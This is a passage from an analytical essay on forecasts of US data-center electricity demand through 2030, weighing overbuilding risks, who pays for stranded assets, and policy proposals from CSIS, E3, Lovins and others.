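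More recent estimates also point to a shortage. Wilden (2026) reports in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* that Bank of America's analysts expect data-center demand to outpace utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030. Howland (2026), in *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*, cites the consulting firm ICF, which expects no spare capacity for growth beyond 2027 in PJM or on Texas's main grid.

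The CSIS model and Berkeley Lab both estimate how much electricity companies would use if they could get it, which can be well above the load that appears on the grid. For example, a data center that has to wait until 2033 for its connection still needs the power in 2030 but adds nothing to that year's load. McGeady writes in *Strategic Perspectives* that demand can grow only as fast as the power system allows. The "slower for longer" growth in the Hitachi Research Institute article is based on the same reasoning.

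The argument makes a forecast hard to test. If load in 2030 falls well short of 84 GW, the CSIS authors can attribute the shortfall to the grid, while London Economics can say that many of the data centers were never real. Delays fit both explanations. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, noted that operators in many regions had lowered their summer forecasts because large customers were connecting more slowly than expected.

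Power plants built for a single data center offer some evidence about which explanation is right. Developers who pay for their own gas turbines probably have a real project that the grid can't serve in time. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry database in which a quarter of planned data-center capacity would use such plants. By mid-2026, however, only 2 GW of this generating capacity was operating, about 2 percent of what had been announced. That is too little to show that most of the waiting demand is real.

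### The 2026 forecasts and actual consumption

Most long-range forecasts have risen since the CSIS papers came out. BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2035 from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December. Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) described the higher figure as fairly conservative compared with forecasts from Goldman Sachs, BCG and McKinsey. BloombergNEF raised its forecast again in July 2026, to 194 GW.

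The latest increase was mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects in seven months. Other forecasters also raised their estimates. EPRI more than doubled its 2024 estimate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). These revisions are weaker evidence than they look if the forecasters are reacting to the same announcements.

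BloombergNEF also published what it calls an upper bound of 207 GW for 2033, which doesn't belong in the same series. This figure is the US share of the 325 GW that chip sales could support. It counts only AI servers and assumes that only chip supply limits construction. The headline *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) could give the impression that this was the firm's forecast, but BloombergNEF expects 63 GW less by 2033 because of limits on energy supply.

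BloombergNEF expects the US to have 118 GW of data centers in 2030, while Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab calculate that data centers will need 148 GW of grid connections. Both expect data centers to use about 12 percent of the country's electricity that year. If they also expect similar total US electricity use, the 30 GW gap comes mostly from utilization, which would be about 63 percent for BloombergNEF and is 50 percent for Berkeley Lab.

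Actual consumption has grown much more slowly than capacity forecasts. Federal figures group data centers with other commercial customers, such as shops and offices. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that commercial use as a whole rose 2.9 percent in 2025, and the US Energy Information Administration expects it to rise another 3.7 percent in 2026. The agency expects total US consumption to rise 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027. In January it had projected 1 percent and 3 percent, so it now expects more of the growth to come in 2026 but nearly the same total over the two years.

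These numbers are compatible with Berkeley Lab's central case. If data centers' consumption grows 22 percent a year from 192 TWh in 2024, it will rise by about 53 TWh in 2026, a little over half of the expected national increase. The utilities' forecasts are harder to reconcile with these numbers. Wilson and colleagues found that those forecasts imply a 29 percent rise in US electricity use from 2025 to 2030. If national consumption grows at the rates the agency now expects for the first two years, it would have to grow about 7.5 percent a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach that level, roughly the pace of the 1960s, when air conditioning spread.

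Peak demand shows a similar gap. NERC expected it to be 11 GW higher in summer 2026 than a year earlier, largely because of data centers. That is a big increase after a decade of almost no growth, but the 166 GW of growth that utilities forecast would require an average increase of 33 GW a year.

Majkut's range of 50 to 84 GW covers only AI data centers, so comparing it with these forecasts requires adding the others. Going by the IEA's figure, the whole sector had roughly 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and CSIS estimates that AI data centers had 4 GW that year. If the other 36 GW stays constant, the range becomes 86 to 120 GW for all US data centers in 2030. BloombergNEF's December 2025 forecast for that year, about 78 GW, was below this range, while the July forecast of 118 GW is near the top of it.

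Berkeley Lab's 148 GW is higher still, but it assumes 50 percent utilization. At 80 percent, the same electricity use would need 93 GW, toward the lower end of the range. The 84 GW that looked aggressive in March 2025 is now close to what some forecasters expect. The Hitachi article's lowest plausible estimate, 50 GW for all data centers, looks too low if it refers to capacity.

The newer figures are also forecasts, so they don't confirm the range. Growing from 40 GW in 2024 to 120 GW in 2030 would mean adding about 13 GW a year. BloombergNEF estimates that the most new data-center demand the US grid has connected in one year is 10 GW.

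## The risk of overbuilding, and planning under uncertainty

Utilities can't wait for forecasters to agree, as Arne Olson of the energy consultancy E3 explains in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth*, a podcast episode from early 2026. A power plant typically takes four to six years to build and a high-voltage line can take ten or more, while a data center can be ready in a year or two. To serve data centers in 2030, a utility has to commit money now, based on a forecast that will almost certainly be too high or too low.

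### Who pays for each mistake

Building too much raises electricity bills because a utility's rates equal its fixed and variable costs divided by the electricity it sells, as Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers*, a white paper from E3. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 TWh, so fixed costs add 5 cents to each kilowatt-hour. It then spends another $500 million a year on plants and lines for data centers that are expected to buy 10 TWh. If all the data centers arrive, the fixed-cost charge stays at 5 cents. If half of them arrive, it rises to 6 cents, and if none do, to 7.5 cents. The unused plants and lines are stranded assets, and the remaining customers pay for them.

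Utilities overbuilt in the 1970s. Electricity demand had grown steadily for two decades, and they committed billions of dollars to nuclear and fossil-fuel plants, assuming it would keep growing. Then energy costs quadrupled, customers conserved, and growth slowed sharply. One public power agency in Washington State defaulted on its bonds in one of the largest municipal failures in US history.

A utility that builds too little has to buy emergency power at high prices and put off maintenance. In the worst case, it has to black out neighborhoods in rotation. AI companies lose too, because their chips sit idle or they build elsewhere. Olson says utilities have traditionally feared shortages more than surpluses and built a little early, since ordinary growth would soon use up any extra capacity.

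Data centers weaken that logic. Olson describes a utility with a million customers and a peak of 5,000 megawatts, whose ordinary growth is easy to predict because it comes from many customers. A single 250-megawatt data center would equal about two years of that growth, and it either gets built or doesn't. Ten of them would raise the peak by half.

A power shortage hurts AI companies directly, while a utility's other customers pay most of the cost of a surplus unless contracts assign the cost differently. AI companies therefore have a reason to prefer high forecasts.

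Customers can pay for a high forecast before anyone builds anything. The grid operator PJM buys generating capacity in advance at auction, and expectations of booming demand pushed prices to a record. In January 2026, weeks after the latest auction, PJM lowered its forecast of demand growth.

A utility can also overbuild for data centers that do arrive. Planners often assume that a data center's average draw will exceed 90 percent of the connection it requests. Bessasparis and colleagues examined measured loads in one large utility's territory and found that only two data centers averaged above 90 percent of even their own peak, and fewer than half averaged above 80 percent. The California utility PG&E found that its data centers peaked at only about 67 percent of their rated load.

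### Can AI pay for itself?

The risk of a lasting surplus depends largely on whether AI earns enough to keep the data centers running. *The AI Power Surge*, from CSIS, treats data centers like factories and adds up the depreciation and interest their owners would have to cover each year. Karl Smith, Majkut and their co-authors wrote off the investment over five years and assumed an interest rate three percentage points above the ten-year Treasury rate. In the highest scenario, the annual total rises from about $30 billion in 2024 to $430 billion in 2030.

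The paper offers two comparisons to show that AI could plausibly earn this much. US software engineers will earn a little over $1 trillion in 2030, so making them 42 percent more productive would be worth about $430 billion. Or a fifth of people in the developed world could pay $160 a month for AI entertainment, which would make AI about as appealing as cable television.

The first comparison contains a mistake. A 42 percent productivity gain would let companies produce the same software with about 30 percent fewer engineers (1 ÷ 1.42 is 0.70), not 40 percent fewer as the authors say. That would save roughly $300 billion in wages. Saving $430 billion would take a gain of about 72 percent. The 42 percent figure works only if companies keep all their engineers and value the extra software at its full cost.

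The test also leaves out much of what AI companies spend. Majkut gives an average industrial electricity price of $84 per megawatt-hour for June 2022. At that price, running 84 GW nonstop would cost another $62 billion a year, before staff, research and profit. AI companies would also have to collect the entire productivity gain as revenue, which would leave their customers no better off. If customers kept half of it, the gain would have to be twice as large. A full comparison of costs and benefits is outside the scope of the CSIS paper, so the test shows only that the required sums aren't absurd.

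The executive summary of Majkut's Aspen chapter makes capital spending look larger than it is. In it, spending grows from $125 billion in 2024 to nearly $2 trillion by 2030, which reads like an annual figure, but the chapter itself gives $2 trillion as the cumulative total through 2030. In the rebuild of the CSIS model, spending in 2030 alone is about $630 billion.

Actual spending has been well above the level in the model. The IEA counts $715 billion for 2026, which adds $143 billion a year to companies' costs if written off over five years. Three years of spending at that rate would bring annual depreciation alone to $429 billion, so the costs that the CSIS authors expected in 2030 could arrive by 2028. The comparison is rough because the $715 billion isn't limited to the United States or to AI.

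Revenue has grown quickly too, roughly fivefold in a year at major AI companies, according to the IEA. That growth is little evidence that revenue covers costs, but the biggest spenders can also draw on their other businesses. *Powering AI*, an article by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that the largest cloud companies have raised capital spending about 50 percent a year since 2022 while keeping strong margins and cash flow. Some smaller AI firms are expanding with heavy debt or negative cash flow. In McKinsey's survey of companies that use AI, only 39 percent reported a measurable effect on earnings.

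For a utility, the finances of a data center's owner may matter more than whether AI makes money in a particular year. A rich technology company can keep a data center open through several years of losses, while a heavily indebted newcomer may not be able to.

### Why overbuilding might happen again

Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, argues that the power sector has made this mistake before and learned nothing from it. The coal industry's failed 1999 forecast of computing's electricity use came during a construction boom in which power companies ordered more than 225 GW of new plants between 1997 and 2003. Most of those plants proved unnecessary, and demand took a decade or two to catch up.

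The *Bottleneck* report from CSIS cites much the same boom, more than 220 GW from 2001 to 2005, as a precedent for building gas plants quickly. The boom is good evidence that the industry can build that fast, but also a warning about what can happen afterwards.

Lovins also cites a review by RMI, the energy institute he co-founded, which found that utilities' forecasts from 2012 to 2023 were 23 percent too high on average. That record is less damning than it looks, because demand was nearly flat in most of those years and almost any forecast of growth would have been too high. More recently, utilities' short-term forecasts have been too low.

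Majkut's doubts about AI have held up poorly. In May 2025 he wrote that language models don't reason, and he questioned whether enough customers would pay for them. Models have since become far more capable, and revenue has multiplied. But his argument about power plants doesn't depend on AI failing. In 2002 some 97 percent of the optical fiber laid for the internet was still unused, even though the internet changed the economy about as much as its enthusiasts expected.

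McKinsey, which has clients in the power and data-center industries, replies that power plants and lines can serve any customer, whereas fiber can only carry data. It estimates that the United States has about 40 GW of spare generating capacity that operators can call on and another 100 GW on the way. Retirements of old plants could remove 50 to 75 GW by 2030. That would leave 65 to 90 GW to meet demand growth, which McKinsey forecasts at about 120 GW. The country as a whole would have a surplus only if growth fell short of that forecast by between a quarter and a half.

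Even in a national shortage, however, some utilities could overbuild. McKinsey also finds that the projects developers have under contract or expect to start within a year add up to about twice its forecast for 2030. A utility that built for all such projects in its territory could end up with far too much capacity. Retiring old plants would absorb some of the surplus, but customers would then pay for replacements earlier than they needed to.

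Majkut and his CSIS co-authors point to other customers who could use the capacity. Chip and battery factories, electric vehicles and conventional computing could together add more than 50 GW to peak demand by 2035. This argument is reasonable for the country over ten or fifteen years but weaker for a utility with an unused substation in 2030. A substation in rural Louisiana can't supply a chip factory in Arizona, and Majkut notes in the Aspen chapter that tariffs and subsidy changes have put many factory investments in doubt.

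### Which proposals still pay off if AI demand disappoints

Majkut and his co-authors recommend a long list of measures, and some depend on AI much more than others.

Interstate transmission depends least on accurate demand forecasts. Lines can operate for 80 years and carry power from any kind of plant to any kind of customer. In the Hitachi Research Institute article, Majkut, McGeady and Callis argue that this flexibility is valuable because planners can't predict where demand will grow, and that regulators undervalue it. Writing alone, Majkut adds that individual states spend too little on lines that benefit a whole region. He wants more federal funding and a single federal agency with authority to approve routes, as interstate gas pipelines already have.

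The argument is strongest for lines that connect regions with different weather and power plants. Some projects in the CSIS report serve narrower needs, such as a Maryland line meant to bring more power to Northern Virginia's data centers, and would lose more of their value if those data centers stopped growing. New lines also take a long time to build. Olson mentions one between Idaho and Oregon that has taken 19 years, so a federal program that started now would probably do little for data centers before 2030.

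The nuclear proposal is riskier. Majkut wants the Department of Energy to sign contracts for power from 10 GW of new reactors, which would help developers borrow the money to build them. The department would later sell the contracts to technology companies or utilities. Majkut considers the risk to public money manageable "given robust demand for the resulting power." But that demand is uncertain, and if it didn't appear, the government could be left with contracts for power that nobody wanted at the contracted price.

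The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost $32 billion, including $18 billion in overruns. At that price, 10 GW would cost around $150 billion. The joint CSIS report says that, to protect taxpayers, the department should pay market rates and shouldn't insure developers against overruns. That would limit the public's losses but leave developers with much of the risk that has kept them from building reactors.

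New reactors would still be useful without AI, because more than 130 GW of US coal plants are at least 40 years old and will need replacing. The CSIS authors' plan for "nuclear computation hubs" depends more on AI demand. It would give loan guarantees and grants to states that pair at least 2 GW of reactors with a 2 GW data center, so each site would be suited to one very large customer.

Majkut also wants new gas plants to leave space and connections for equipment that captures their carbon dioxide. This costs little at the design stage and makes later retrofits cheaper, whatever happens to AI. It protects against stricter climate policy but not against overbuilding, since a gas plant is unnecessary with or without room for carbon capture if its data center is never built. Delaying the retirement of coal plants is easier to reverse than building new gas plants, though the old plants pollute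 more and need expensive maintenance. The CSIS authors expect these delays to happen mostly without federal orders.

If a data center powered by a private, off-grid plant fails, its investors bear the loss, as they should. McGeady, Majkut and their co-authors say that such plants pose no financial risk to ratepayers and want federal regulators to leave them alone. Ratepayers don't bear the plants' construction costs, but they could still be affected, because off-grid plants compete with utilities for scarce turbines and for natural gas. Customers on the grid also lose the chance to share its fixed costs with a large new user.

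The authors would use federal money to keep the cost of new transmission off household bills, because a line serves many customers at once and its cost is hard to assign to one data center. But if demand falls short of forecasts, federal money only moves the loss from ratepayers to taxpayers. It also gives data centers less reason to limit what they ask for. Power is such a small part of a data center's total cost that the owners could afford to pay more of the bill.

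### Cutting use at peak hours

The cheapest way to avoid stranded power plants is to reduce the need for new ones. In the Hitachi article, Majkut and his co-authors suggest that data-center operators could promise to use less power at peak hours in return for a faster connection. Few operators have wanted to do this in the past, because computing is worth much more to them than the power they would save, but the long wait for connections could change their minds.

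The Duke University study *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much new load the existing system could serve on these terms. It covered 22 grid areas with 95 percent of the country's peak load. It added a constant new load to each area and calculated how often that load would have to shrink to keep total demand below the peak that planners already prepare for.

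| Share of the new load's yearly electricity given up | Equivalent time fully off | New load the system could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours a year | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 hours a year | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 hours a year | 126 GW |

At the lowest level, the average cut would last 1.7 hours. In nearly 90 percent of the hours that required a cut, at least half of the new load could keep running.

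This and the CSIS rule that each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of supply can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The rule applies to a data center whose operator insists on full power at all times, including the few busiest hours of the year, when the system has little capacity to spare. The system has a lot to spare the rest of the year.

The Duke figures are an upper estimate, because Norris and colleagues didn't model transmission limits. They also warn that the country will still need new plants and a larger grid. The spare capacity is spread more evenly than the data centers. PJM could take about 13 GW of new demand at the lowest level of cuts and 18 GW at the middle one. Majkut and his co-authors expect data centers in Virginia, most of which is in PJM's territory, to grow by about 15 GW between 2024 and 2030, which would use up most or all of PJM's spare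 capacity.

Shana Ramirez, a co-author of the E3 white paper, thinks people exaggerate how flexible AI data centers are, since many have contracts that make interruptions expensive. If interrupted, many would probably switch to their own generators, most of which burn fossil fuels. Even so, flexible connections, unlike power plants, leave nothing to pay off if AI demand falls short of expectations.

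### Making data centers carry the risk

E3 agrees with Majkut that planners should act before they know how much demand will come, writing in *Load Growth Is Here to Stay, but Are Data Centers?* (2024) that "uncertainty is no reason for paralysis." Majkut and his co-authors focus mostly on how to supply the power sooner, while E3 focuses on who would pay if the forecast turned out wrong.

Bessasparis and colleagues recommend planning for a range of outcomes and updating it often. Some utilities already try to allow for uncertainty, including Georgia Power, which gives each proposed project a probability, runs thousands of simulations and plans around the middle result. But its expected large loads still fell by 6 GW in one quarter of 2025 because projects dropped out, and a better forecasting method can't do much about customers being free to leave.

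Ramirez therefore wants data centers to make larger financial commitments as the utility takes on more risk. A developer who is only asking about a site would put down little. Once the utility started building, the developer would have to provide much more collateral or pay for the new equipment directly.

Payment terms can greatly affect how much power data-center developers request. In Ohio, state regulators approved rules that require new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for 12 years for at least 85 percent of the power they request, even if they use less. Requests then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to Bessasparis and colleagues. McKinsey puts the later figure at 5.64 GW, perhaps because it used a different date or a stricter count. By either figure, requests fell by more than half. Some of the withdrawn projects may have moved to states with easier terms, so the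 drop doesn't prove that they were all speculative.

These contracts last twelve years, but Lovins says a large power plant takes 20 to 30 years to pay for itself. A promise to pay is also worth little if the customer is a subsidiary with no other assets, because its parent company can let it go bankrupt. Lovins proposes that developers buy a bond or insurance to cover their payments. An insurer with its own money at stake would judge how likely the data center was to fail. If developers are right that the risk is small, the coverage should be cheap.

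Utilities across the country have introduced special terms for large customers, and E3's *Large loads and data centers* page lists a May 2026 comparison of these terms. It also lists a study of electricity rates that E3 wrote for Amazon, one of the largest data-center owners, so the consultancy isn't disinterested either. Still, such contracts would strengthen Majkut's program, because they protect ratepayers without federal money and test whether the demand is real before a utility spends much on it.

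Better data would also help, whether demand turns out to be high or low. Bessasparis and colleagues point out that the United States has no complete inventory of its data centers and that many owners don't disclose how much power they use. Requiring them to report it would cost far less than building one unnecessary power plant.

Public opposition has made the forecasts even more uncertain. In the Hitachi article, Majkut and his co-authors warned that anger over rising electricity rates could turn voters against AI infrastructure. Lovins also lists water use, noise and emissions among common local issues. McKinsey reports that community opposition postponed 4 GW of projects in the first quarter of 2026. Developers can often move a blocked project to another county, leaving the utility with any substation it has already built for them.
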